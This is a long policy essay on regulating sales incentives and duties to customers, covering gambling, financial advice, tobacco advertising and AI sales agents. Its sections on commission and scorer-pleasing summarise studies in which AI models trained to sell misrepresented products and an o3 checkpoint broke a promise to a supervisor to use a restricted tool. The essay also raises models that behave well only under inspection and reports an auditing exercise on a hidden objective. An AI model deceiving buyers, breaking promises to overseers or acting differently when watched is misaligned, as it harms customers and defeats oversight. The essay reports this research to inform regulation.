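British gambling companies give their biggest spenders free bets, tickets to events and a personal host. At one operator, 2% of customers supplied 83% of deposits, according to figures the Gambling Commission collected before it tightened the rules in October 2020. Operators must now check that customers can afford the spending, and look for signs of harm, before admitting them to such a scheme. A senior manager with a personal licence must be accountable for the scheme. The Commission's guidance also warns against bonuses that reward hosts for what their customers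 spend or lose. The industry's trade body later reported that membership of these schemes had fallen by about 70%, but this does not show that the people who left gambled less.

### What takes the place of commission in an AI agent

A training reward can influence an AI agent much as a commission influences a salesperson. A model rewarded for each purchase will learn to write in ways that produce purchases. An instruction in the system prompt to favour higher-margin products can have a similar effect without any training, as the flight-booking tests showed. A company can delete that instruction in seconds, but a model trained to sell will still write that way after the reward is removed.

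In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to sell electronics. Each model wrote two pitches from a real Amazon product description, and 20 simulated buyers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. The simpler method trained the model on the pitch that most buyers preferred. The other also trained it to predict the buyers' comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, using GPT-4o to judge whether each pitch misrepresented the description.

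| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

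The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different rows. The first figure is how far the trained model's share of contests exceeded an even split, not a rise in sales volume.

The absolute changes are small. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% means roughly 27 misleading pitches among the 1,024 products instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The rate rose in all four rows, and in four more runs with a different set of simulated buyers, but runs that start from the same two models are not independent evidence. If the increase is real, it would add about 3,200 misleading pitches per million. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but in one example the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which was not in the product description.

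El and Zou also showed real people pairs of descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so what the model learned from simulated buyers also worked on humans, at least by this measure. Nobody spent any money, and the check did not measure whether people were misled.

### Learning to please the scorer

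Training may also teach a model to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

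The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

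These tests used coding tasks, not sales, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. But the result supports the concern that a model trained to sell may keep selling even when instructed in its system prompt to put the customer first. The model might also behave well in an inspection because it expects the inspector to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models during training, when auditors can compare earlier and later versions.

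### How much must an agent favour the company?

Suppose a customer can take a $600 flight that pays the booking site nothing, or an equally good $1,200 flight that pays it 20% commission. The dearer flight costs the customer $600 more and earns the site $240. If the agent adds the company's gain to the customer's, it will choose the dearer flight only if it values a company dollar at more than

(1,200 − 600) ÷ (0.20 × 1,200) = 2.5 customer dollars

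| Commission | Company's gain | A company dollar must count for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12 | 50 customer dollars |
| 10% | $120 | 5 customer dollars |
| 20% | $240 | 2.5 customer dollars |
| 50% | $600 | 1 customer dollar |

An agent that valued both equally would therefore never recommend the more expensive flight at an ordinary commission rate. The threshold falls if the more expensive flight is better. For example, if its departure time is worth $200 to the customer, her loss is $400, and the threshold at 20% commission is about 1.7.

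Real models do not seem to make this calculation. Wu and colleagues fitted a more detailed version to the models' choices, which measured the customer's cost against her wealth and added a term for a general tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most models showed a moderate or strong general tendency, and they responded less consistently to the commission than to the customer's cost. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations, although it cuts the threshold from 50 to 2.5. The instruction to favour sponsors apparently mattered more than the amount they paid. A cap on commission, like Australia's for life insurance, might therefore have little effect on such an agent's behaviour, although it would give the company less reason to write the instruction.

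A reward based on customer spending is worse than any row in the table. The more expensive flight scores 1,200 and the cheaper one 600, so the agent gets a higher reward when the customer pays more, even if no airline pays commission.

### Keeping sales out of the training reward

The closest equivalent to a commission ban would forbid developers and deployers to train an agent to maximise purchases, spending or conversion (the share of conversations that end in a sale). An auditor could check this by reading the code that calculates the reward and the records of the training run. They could also give the model the same test conversations before and after training to see whether it had become pushier.

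The rule would have to cover the choice of training examples as well as scores. El and Zou's simpler method used no numerical reward, and a shop could copy it by training a model on past chats that ended in a purchase. A company could also use a substitute measure, such as customers' ratings just after they buy, which may reward a pleasant pitch for a bad product. Or it could skip training, try 20 system prompts on real customers and keep the one that sells most. Auditors should ask how the company chose its prompts and how it pays the people who write them. At some of the firms the FSA reviewed, managers who checked sales also earned bonuses on them, and an AI team with a sales target would have the same conflict of interest.

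### Separating recommendations from advertising

Another possible rule would withhold information about who pays from the part of the system that recommends products. Advertisements could still appear outside the recommendation, as they do in ChatGPT. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests that companies may have to build walls between their services.

This rule is the easiest to test, because auditors can change the sponsors in a copy of the agent and check whether its recommendations stay the same. *TourMart* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether the agent's wording also steers people. A simulated traveller considers the same travel packages twice, once with a message from an agent that knows about the commission and once with a plain list of facts. Steering is measured as the difference between the two acceptance rates. Simulated travellers may respond differently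 from people, so auditors would need to check some results with real customers.

A company could evade the rule by removing cheap products from the catalogue before the agent sees it. The agent would then choose impartially from a biased list, so changing the sponsors would not reveal the bias. The auditor would need to compare the catalogue with the wider market. A shop could also favour its own brands, as the Australian banks did, so the rule should cover profit margins as well as payments from sponsors.

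### Disclosing the objective to the regulator

The mildest rule would let companies train agents however they like but require them to tell the regulator what they train for, which sales figures they track and who pays them. It would not stop any harmful practice by itself, but it would help the regulator decide what to investigate.

It is also the hardest to verify. A company could report that it trains for "long-term customer value" without explaining that this means the customer's value to the company. Tests might not reveal what the model had learned, either. In an exercise at Anthropic that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. A regulator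 that relies on test conversations alone could also miss a hidden objective.

Disclosure is probably enough for an ordinary shop's agent, since customers know that a shop wants to sell. Agents that advise on loans, investments or medicines should be trained without any sales measure, and should keep advertising separate from advice. A complete ban on sponsors would go further, but it could repeat the problem that followed Britain's commission ban. Many people use free assistants partly funded by advertising, and those with the least money would find it hardest to pay for a replacement. Separating advertising from advice lets the company keep earning from advertisements, though probably less than it could from selling recommendations.

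## Duties to the individual customer: suitability, loyalty and protection from harm

Rules on pay weaken a seller's reason to give bad advice, but they do not require the advice to be good. Financial regulators have developed several duties that do, and each requires more than honesty. Gambling regulators have added a duty to step in when a customer seems to be coming to harm.

### One annuity under five duties

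A variable annuity is a retirement product that invests the customer's money in funds and can later pay her an income. Suppose an American broker has a 60-year-old customer with $100,000 to invest. The broker can sell her an annuity that costs her 3% a year and pays him a 7% commission, or a similar one that costs her 1.2% a year and pays him 2%. The more expensive annuity costs her $1,800 more in the first year and earns him $5,000 more.

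If a broker only has to deal honestly with a customer, he may recommend a more expensive annuity as long as he describes it accurately. He does not have to ask whether she can afford to lock the money away.

FINRA's suitability rule requires a broker to ask about a customer's circumstances. The broker must understand a product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors, and must have reasonable grounds to believe that it suits this customer's age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. The broker must also avoid recommending too many trades. If a broker is choosing between two annuities with withdrawal charges, neither is suitable for a customer who will need the cash next year. If she won't need it then, both are probably suitable, and the broker may sell the one that pays him more.

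Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, replaced suitability for recommendations to ordinary American investors in June 2020. A broker must act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation, without putting the firm's or the broker's own interest first. The rule has four parts:

- **Disclosure:** the firm tells the customer in writing about its fees, the limits of its service and its conflicts of interest.
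- **Care:** the broker weighs the product's risks, rewards and costs, considers reasonable alternatives that the firm offers, and has a sound basis for believing that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
- **Conflict of interest:** the firm identifies its conflicts and discloses or removes them. It must reduce those that tempt individual brokers, and end sales contests and quotas for particular securities over a limited period.
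- **Compliance:** the firm has written procedures for achieving all of this.

The broker now needs a reason other than the commission to recommend the more expensive annuity, such as a guarantee that the customer values. But the SEC chose not to define "best interest", and the broker does not have to find the cheapest product on the market. The duty also normally ends once he makes the recommendation.

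Britain's Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, and it continues to apply after a customer buys. The FCA requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The duty covers lenders and insurers as well as investment firms, and applies to a product's design and price. It is not simply a stricter version of the American rule, because it does not turn every seller into an impartial adviser. Most distinctively, firms must monitor what happens to their customers, including vulnerable ones, and their boards must review the results every year.

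Regulators can use outcome figures to identify a bad product without reading any sales conversations. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance tops up an ordinary motor insurance payout when a car is written off. The FCA found that insurers were paying out only 6% of GAP premiums in claims, while some sellers took up to 70% in commission. In early 2024, firms with about 80% of the market agreed to pause sales.

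A fiduciary duty is the most demanding standard. An American investment adviser must serve the client's best interest throughout the relationship, and must either remove a conflict of interest or explain it well enough for the client to give informed consent. Traditional trust law is stricter and generally forbids trustees from profiting from their position without permission. An adviser with a fiduciary duty would struggle to justify the 3% annuity.

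### Do stricter duties change what brokers sell?

In a 2022 paper on variable annuities, Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that commissions ranged from nothing to more than 10% of the customer's payment, and that brokers earned more for selling annuities with higher costs. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the customer's. In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-cost annuities then fell by 52%, and insurers offered relatively more low-cost ones.

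A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, before it fully took effect, so much of the change came from firms preparing for it. Other market developments may explain part of the fall, but they would not obviously move sales from expensive annuities to cheap ones.

Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi used a comparison that depends less on timing. Courts in some US states already held brokers to a fiduciary duty, while courts in neighbouring states did not. The economists compared annuity sales in counties on either side of these borders, where customers should be fairly similar. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 invested for 20 years at 5%, the increase would add about $12,900.

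Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that returns rose at least partly because the duty improved the advice itself, and not only because legal costs drove weaker firms out of the market. Their data came from one large financial company, so the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, two studies with different methods support the same conclusion, which is better evidence than exists for most of the mechanisms in these industries. Neither study covers Regulation Best Interest. State regulators who examined brokers in that rule's first year found many still relying on their old suitability procedures.

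### The duty to step in when a gambler is losing control

A broker can wait for the customer to ask for advice, but the Gambling Commission requires online gambling operators in Great Britain to identify customers who may be at risk, act, and evaluate what the action achieved. Operators must also consider what might make a particular customer more vulnerable. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), in a version that took effect in October 2023, stresses acting early.

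Operators must monitor at least seven kinds of signal. The right-hand column suggests what a deployer might look for in an AI agent's conversations.

| Signal | In a gambling account | In conversations with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | Losses far above those of most customers | Purchases that take a growing share of the income the user has mentioned |
| Pattern of spending | Larger deposits straight after a loss | Requests for a new loan to repay the last one |
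| Time | Sessions that run through the night | Repeated buying in the early hours |
| Behaviour | Chasing losses | Asking how to win back money from a bad investment |
| Contact from the customer | Telling staff about debts | Writing that the rent is late |
| Use of safety tools | Raising a deposit limit again and again | Switching off a spending limit |
| Account details | Declined deposits, many payment cards | Failed payments |

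An operator can respond to indicators of harm by sending the customer a message, limiting deposits or closing the account. When the operator classes an indicator as strong, the Gambling Commission's rule requires automated action, and a member of staff must then review each automated decision. The operator must also stop sending that customer marketing and new bonuses. The rule's weak point is that the operator decides which indicators are strong and loses revenue with each one it adds to the list.

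The effect of a warning is hard to measure. An operator may find that customers deposited 30% less in the month after a warning, but it warned them because they had just had an unusually heavy month, and many would have cut back anyway. The operator would learn more from a randomised comparison of two messages.

Since February 2025, operators have also had to run a financial check when a customer's deposits, minus withdrawals, exceed £150 in 30 days. Customers usually do not notice the check. It searches public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court judgments, so it will miss someone who is spending their savings. The Commission has piloted a more detailed assessment, based on credit records, for people with much larger losses.

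In March 2023 companies in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million over failures to protect customers and prevent money laundering. One customer had opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. At that rate, the customer would have passed today's £150 threshold in about eight seconds, if all the money was newly deposited. Another 331 people were able to gamble with William Hill after excluding themselves from Mr Green, a brand in the same group.

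### RTM and 1,389 marketing emails

An operator that collects all this information can also use it to sell. A recovered problem gambler, known in court as RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over how it had used his data between 2017 and 2019. Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026) reports that he received about 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018 and lost more than £45,000 over roughly a decade. The company held around 500 pieces of data about him at any one time. It classed him as a high-value customer and, when he stopped logging in, marked him as someone to win back.

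RTM's actions had indicated consent to cookies and marketing. Data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and he argued that his addiction meant his was not. In January 2025 the High Court agreed, finding that his gambling had impaired his ability to choose.

The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that clearly signified agreement, and that it was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company does not have to show what was in the customer's mind, and whether he was vulnerable is irrelevant. The judges also found that the High Court had not been entitled to conclude that the company used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing.

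The judges also rejected a middle position, suggested by both the company and the Information Commissioner, in which an operator's knowledge of a gambling problem would affect consent. Their approach is workable for a business that cannot know its customers' state of mind, but less convincing for one that has 500 pieces of data about each customer.

RTM can still argue that the data was processed unfairly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points to Lord Justice Warby's remark that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised that person's ability to choose. The remark does not bind other courts. RTM's claims about unfair processing have gone back to the High Court, which could decide whether valid consent, given by ticking a box, excuses marketing to someone whose own data shows signs of addiction.

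### What the operator has to know

Gamblers who sue for negligence have had little success. In *Gibson v Betfair*, which reached the Court of Appeal in December 2025, a property owner sued after losing over £1.4 million. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, psychiatrists agreed that he had a gambling disorder, but the trial judge found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about it. The property owner also argued that bets taken in breach of an operator's licence were void. According to another law firm, CMS, a judge replied that this would cause chaos because every losing gambler could try to reclaim their stakes.

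The family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021, brought a wider claim. Claims Journal's *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026) reports that they accused Betfair of encouraging him to bet and making his gambling disorder worse. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026, finding that the evidence did not establish that he had the disorder. *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* (Andrews, 2026), written for the barristers' chambers that helped to defend Betfair, reports the judge's view that an operator would probably owe a duty only if it knew of a diagnosis or saw behaviour so extreme that it showed a total loss of control. Breaking the regulator's code does not create such a duty, partly because the code covers much milder harm and is too imprecise for civil claims.

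The judge also gave weight to personal autonomy, and most gamblers would object to an operator that treated every losing streak as an illness. But a company that worried only about lawsuits would now have a reason not to look closely at its customers' gambling, since it is unlikely to be liable for harm it does not know about. The Commission's rule counters that incentive by requiring the company to look.

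### The same signal can trigger help or a sales pitch

A model that predicts which gamblers will deposit heavily next week will pick many of the same people as a model that predicts who is losing control of their gambling. Both models can use the same betting records, so banning marketers from using data collected to protect customers would not be enough.

Search advertising has the same problem. *ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search* (2026) reports that a paid advertisement from a betting affiliate, a site that earns money by sending customers to bookmakers, appeared on a search for "self exclusion bookies". Someone searching for this may well be trying to stop gambling. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority ruled that the affiliate had not targeted the advertisement responsibly.

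A gambling operator has to infer distress from a customer's deposits, but a chatbot user may tell an AI agent directly that she has lost her job and cannot sleep. This makes it easier to protect her, and it also helps a sales agent choose the most effective moment and wording for a pitch.

Regulators could require agents to put protecting a customer ahead of selling when they use that customer's information. Once an agent has information that would worry a careful salesperson, it should stop promoting to that customer, including in later conversations. Auditors could check this by comparing the users who receive the most promotion with users overall. If 5% of all users show markers of harm but 30% of the most heavily targeted users do, the company is concentrating its selling on people in trouble, whatever its stated policy. Auditors could also run the same request with and without a sentence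 about losing a job. If the agent recommends a sponsor's loan in 20% of the conversations without that sentence and 35% of those with it, the agent is promoting more to vulnerable customers when it should be promoting less.

### Proposals that AI agents owe their users loyalty

Several scholars want AI companies to have something like an adviser's fiduciary duty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) bases the duty on what a developer's design invites people to do. A developer that builds an assistant for advice or support presents it as acting for the user, who comes to rely on it over months without any means of checking its training. Lange argues that this amounts to an undertaking to act in the user's interest, even if the developer denies it in the terms of service.

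Lange argues that four duties follow. Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own or a third party's interests ahead of the user's. Care requires competent judgement, including an effort to discover harm. Candour covers what the developer tells users, and good faith limits its reasons for changing the product. The duty of care goes much further than the Ashton ruling, because a developer that could detect a pattern of harm and does not look for it has already breached the duty. Lange acknowledges the drawback that a company has to observe its users more closely to protect them.

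Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would apply the duty to agents designed to behave like human advisers. Erickson argues that the duty can rest on the companies that design and deploy the agent, in reply to the common objection that a chatbot is a tool and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson also answers the objection that a loyal agent would be bossy, arguing that it could warn a user about vaping and still recommend a vape. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that a company should not deploy an agent if it cannot make the agent act in good faith because it does not understand the model.

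In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a similar fiduciary proposal for social media companies, arguing that a company whose profits depend on exploiting users' attention cannot also be loyal to them. They also feared that the fiduciary label would replace stronger measures, such as limits on the business model. Lange partly accepts this criticism, confining the duty to long-term assistants and treating it as an addition to regulation.

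### Whose agent is it?

An agent's principal is the person the agent acts for. A shop that supplies an AI agent writes the agent's instructions and takes the profit, so the shop appears to be the principal. Customers do not expect a shop's sales assistant to be loyal to them, or to have a duty to recommend a rival's cheaper kettle.

When a customer lets a shop's AI agent reorder detergent with her money without asking her, the agent is acting for her as well as for the shop. Owens and Law compare such agents to estate agents. Many US states let an estate agent represent both buyer and seller if both consent, although Owens and Law say this is impossible because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Estate agents who represent both usually give neither side full loyalty. A better rule would require an AI agent to follow the customer's interest in any choice it makes without asking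 her, such as the brand or the size.

Lange divides responsibility between companies according to what each controls. The company that sets the training target owes loyalty in choosing it, and the company that controls monitoring owes care. Companies that share control share the duties. This fits the split between developer and deployer fairly well, but Lange leaves aside models that people download and run themselves, and does not work out what happens when an outside party captures the developer's decisions. A sponsor's contract raises a similar worry, though it is not quite the same as capture.

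### Can anyone check loyalty?

"Act in the user's best interest" is too vague to test directly. Lange's account is a more practical starting point because it treats a conflict of interest as a breach even if no harm results. A trustee who puts trust money into her own business has broken her duty even if the business does well. An auditor could therefore look for conflicts of interest without deciding what the best advice would have been.

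Lange distinguishes three kinds of measures that companies use to train AI. Signals of real benefit to the user create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and become a loyalty problem if the company leaves a known flaw uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to keeping users or making money from them create a conflict from the start. The company must remove such a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the engagement team from the team that designs training, having outsiders review the training and keeping records of decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

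Neutralising a conflict of interest may not work well, because training builds an engagement target into the model's behaviour, and Lange concedes that current methods struggle to separate the two. Conflicts over sponsors are easier to check, by swapping the sponsors in a test copy. Passing that test would not satisfy Lange, because the company would still have the same interest in its next decision. But a regulator can reasonably approximate loyalty by testing the model's behaviour well and inspecting the reward used to train it.

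### Seller, adviser and the law on general chatbots

Lange and Erickson both make the duty depend heavily on how an agent presents itself. A company could therefore try to avoid the duty by renaming its "financial coach" a "shopping helper" and changing nothing else. American brokers benefited from a similar ambiguity in their titles for years. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it said that a broker who is not also a registered adviser should generally not use the title "adviser".

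*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, a law review article, suggests regulating an AI system by what it does rather than how it is presented. AI that gives professional advice would carry the duties of the profession whose work it does, and a system working without human supervision would need a licence in advance. This approach is harder to evade, because an agent that asks about a user's debts and then recommends a loan is advising her, whatever it is called. A sensible rule would let an agent's presentation add to its duties but never reduce them.

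Current law only partly covers general chatbots. In November 2025 the FCA said that neither the financial ombudsman nor the compensation scheme covers advice from general-purpose AI tools. Earlier that year, the EU's securities regulator warned investors that public AI tools are generally not authorised to give investment advice. But a British bank that offers customers a chatbot is still bound by the Consumer Duty. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review of how AI could change retail finance, and a committee of MPs criticised regulators for waiting to see what happens.

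US law defines an investment adviser as someone paid to advise others about securities, but exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as newsletters. A chatbot that knows a user's salary looks much less like a newsletter, and companies are moving toward more personal advice. Owens and Law report that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, to offer guidance based on users' income, debts and spending. It is unsettled whether the exemption would cover such a service.

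In 2023 the SEC proposed a loyalty rule for software. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Firms complained that the definition of this technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even if adopted, the rule would not have applied to a chatbot company that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

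### A payday lender's chatbot on every rung

Suppose a British woman asks a free chatbot for help with money. She takes home £1,700 a month and spends £1,650, including payments on £2,400 of card debt. She needs another £300 for her rent by Friday. A payday lender sponsors the chatbot and pays its operator £40 for each new borrower.

The lender offers £300 for 30 days at a charge of £72, or £300 over ten months at £48 a month. With the 30-day loan, she would owe £372 after a month and have only £50 to repay it. If she borrowed the remaining £322 on the same terms, she would owe £399 a month later. The ten-month loan only just fits her budget and costs £180 in charges. A credit union, a lender owned by its members, might charge 3% a month. If she repaid £50 a month, she would clear that loan in seven months and pay about £36 in interest.

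Regulation Best Interest covers investments, not loans, and does not apply in Britain. The table therefore applies the principle behind each duty to the same conversation.

| Duty | What the chatbot must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest dealing | Give the charges and repayment dates correctly, and avoid passing off a paid recommendation as neutral | Recommend the 30-day loan without asking about her income |
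| Suitability | Ask about her income, spending and debts, and rule out the 30-day loan | Recommend the ten-month loan because she can just afford it |
| Regulation Best Interest | Disclose the £40, compare the loans it can offer, and have a reason other than the payment for its choice | Perhaps leave out the credit union, if it offers only the sponsor's loans and has made that limit clear |
| Consumer Duty | Avoid foreseeable harm and point her to help with her debts; the companies must track how many borrowers miss payments or borrow again, and fix the problem | Promote the sponsor's loans to people who can afford them, if the price is fair |
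| Fiduciary duty | Suggest asking the landlord for more time, a free debt adviser and the credit union; remove the sponsor's influence or obtain her informed consent | Explain how payday loans work if she still wants one |

Suitability brings the largest practical gain because it rules out the loan most likely to trap her. British lenders already have to check that borrowers can afford to repay, so a lender following the rules should refuse her the 30-day loan whatever the chatbot recommends. The deployer may also have duties, because a company that earns money by introducing borrowers to lenders generally needs FCA authorisation as a credit broker.

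A suitability rule still lets the chatbot sell the customer a loan that costs five times as much as the credit union's. Regulation Best Interest would help if the credit union's loan were among those the chatbot can offer, but the sponsor has a strong incentive to exclude it. Monitoring under the Consumer Duty could show that too many borrowers are falling behind on repayments, but only after some already have.

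Only the fiduciary duty reliably gets her the cheaper options, but the company then earns nothing from the conversation. That may be acceptable if it can earn money from conversations about holidays and mattresses. Erickson discusses a similar case, a platform funded by payday lenders that gives advice on small-business loans, and would require it to disclose the funding. Disclosure would do little for her, because knowing who funds the chatbot would not tell her that a credit union might lend her the same £300.

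## Limits on sales methods, products and audiences

A duty to give good advice still lets the seller sell. Other rules ban a sales method, delay purchases or forbid selling to some customers. They are usually easy to enforce, because an inspector can spot a banned billboard without working out whether it misled anyone. But the seller still has the same budget and the same reason to sell, and can switch to whatever the law allows.

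### Tobacco advertising after 1998

In November 1998 the biggest US cigarette companies settled with 46 states that wanted compensation for the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to give up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoons and branded merchandise such as caps, and not to target young people.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) shows what they spent on marketing before and after, in the dollars of each year.

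| Year | Outdoor advertising | Magazines | Price discounts | All cigarette marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $295 million | $281 million | Not listed separately | $6.7 billion |
| 1999 | $54 million | $377 million | Not listed separately | $8.2 billion |
| 2000 | $9 million | $295 million | Not listed separately | $9.6 billion |
| 2003 | $33 million | $156 million | $10.8 billion | $15.1 billion |
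| 2022 | $3 million | $5 million | $6.9 billion | $8.0 billion |

After the billboards came down, the cigarette companies moved some of the money into other marketing. In 1999 their spending on outdoor and transit advertising fell by $276 million, while their spending on magazines and in-store displays rose by $135 million. But their total marketing spending rose by $1.5 billion, over five times what they had saved on outdoor and transit advertising, so most of the increase must have had another cause. The companies had raised cigarette prices sharply to pay for the settlement, and special offers probably helped them keep customers who would have balked at the new price.

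By 2022, price discounts made up 85.9% of cigarette marketing spending, or about 79 cents for every pack sold. A ban on advertising does not stop companies from cutting prices. Companies also moved into new products. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, spending on e-cigarette marketing grew from $198 million in 2015 to $859 million in 2021.

Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, predicted that the ban on outdoor advertising would change little. They found that a comprehensive set of advertising bans cuts tobacco consumption by about 6.3%, while a limited set does little or nothing. The usual explanation is that a company barred from one medium can buy nearly as much attention in another, until few media are left. US cigarette sales did fall by 10% in 1999, but the price rises are the obvious reason.

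Later evidence is mixed. *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption* found that bans also reduce smoking in developing countries. But none of the four reviews covered by *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* found a clear reduction. A newer analysis of 16 studies, summarised by the BMJ Group in January 2025, linked bans to 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. Most of those studies looked at partial bans, so Saffer and Chaloupka may have been too pessimistic about them. However, most also had no direct comparison group, and governments that restrict advertising often raise tobacco taxes too, so an effect nearer 6% seems more plausible.

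### Slower games, smaller stakes and simpler bonuses

Britain limits the design of gambling products as well as their advertising. Since October 2021, each spin of an online slot game has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The Gambling Commission also banned autoplay and sounds that celebrate a payout no bigger than the stake. In January 2025 it extended similar rules to other online casino games, with a minimum of five seconds per game. That spring, Britain also capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for customers aged 18 to 24.

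Together these rules limit how fast someone can lose money. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour and stake at most £7,200. If the game pays back 96% of stakes, the player would lose £288 on average, or £115 with a £2 limit. The rules do not limit how many hours someone plays.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared the six months before the 2021 rules with the six months after. The share of accounts losing over £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, and the share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. But total monthly sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million, so the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%.

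The effect of the stake cap is similarly unclear. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the cap. Operators kept £3.82 per slots session, down from £4.01, but their total takings from slots rose by 12%. The per-session figure is unreliable because some operators had changed how they measure a session. Active accounts rose by only 6%, so the average account lost about 6% more. This does not prove the cap failed, because losses might have grown faster without it. An official evaluation should give a better answer, and the Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

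Some academics wanted casino games to take at least a minute. The Gambling Commission replied in *Regulatory decisions* that much slower games would be less enjoyable and might send people to other kinds of gambling. That could make things worse, because players lose £1.12 a minute on casino games and 32p on slots. Players can also leave the regulated market. *UKGC Study* (2026), an article on the affiliate site Gambling.com, reports that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites also used licensed ones. This shows that licensed operators' customers can easily reach illegal sites, but not that the limits pushed anyone there.

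Since 19 January 2026, gambling operators can no longer make a bonus depend on trying two kinds of gambling, such as betting and slots. They also can't require customers to stake bonus money more than ten times before withdrawing winnings. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling promotions to be safer and simpler* (2025) gives the example of a £10 bonus that a customer had to stake 50 times, or £500 in bets. On a game that keeps 4% of stakes, a customer would lose £20 on average, twice the value of the bonus. Under the new limit, the average loss would be £4.

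### Cold calls and time to reconsider

Britain banned most cold calls about pensions in January 2019. Customers can recognise a breach of the ban themselves, which is true of few other sales rules. They do not have to judge the offer, because a cold call about pensions is already a warning sign. Fraudsters ignore the ban, however, and can reach savers through social media instead.

Cancellation rights let customers change their minds. British customers usually have 14 days to cancel a financial product bought online or by phone, and 30 days for a pension or life insurance. US federal law gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door purchases. But when the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers for a 2014 article, most respondents said customers rarely or never cancelled. Someone who still believes the sales pitch has no reason to cancel, and others forget or put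 it off.

A wait before the sale should work better, because a customer who does nothing does not get the product. Since 2015 British car dealers have usually had to wait two clear days after explaining GAP insurance before selling it. An FCA evaluation in 2018 estimated that dealers' sales fell by roughly a fifth. The insurance was still poor value years later, so the wait reduced bad purchases without improving the product. First-time buyers of some high-risk investments must now wait 24 hours.

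### Hospitals that restricted drug representatives

Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals limited what drug representatives could do on their premises. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere.

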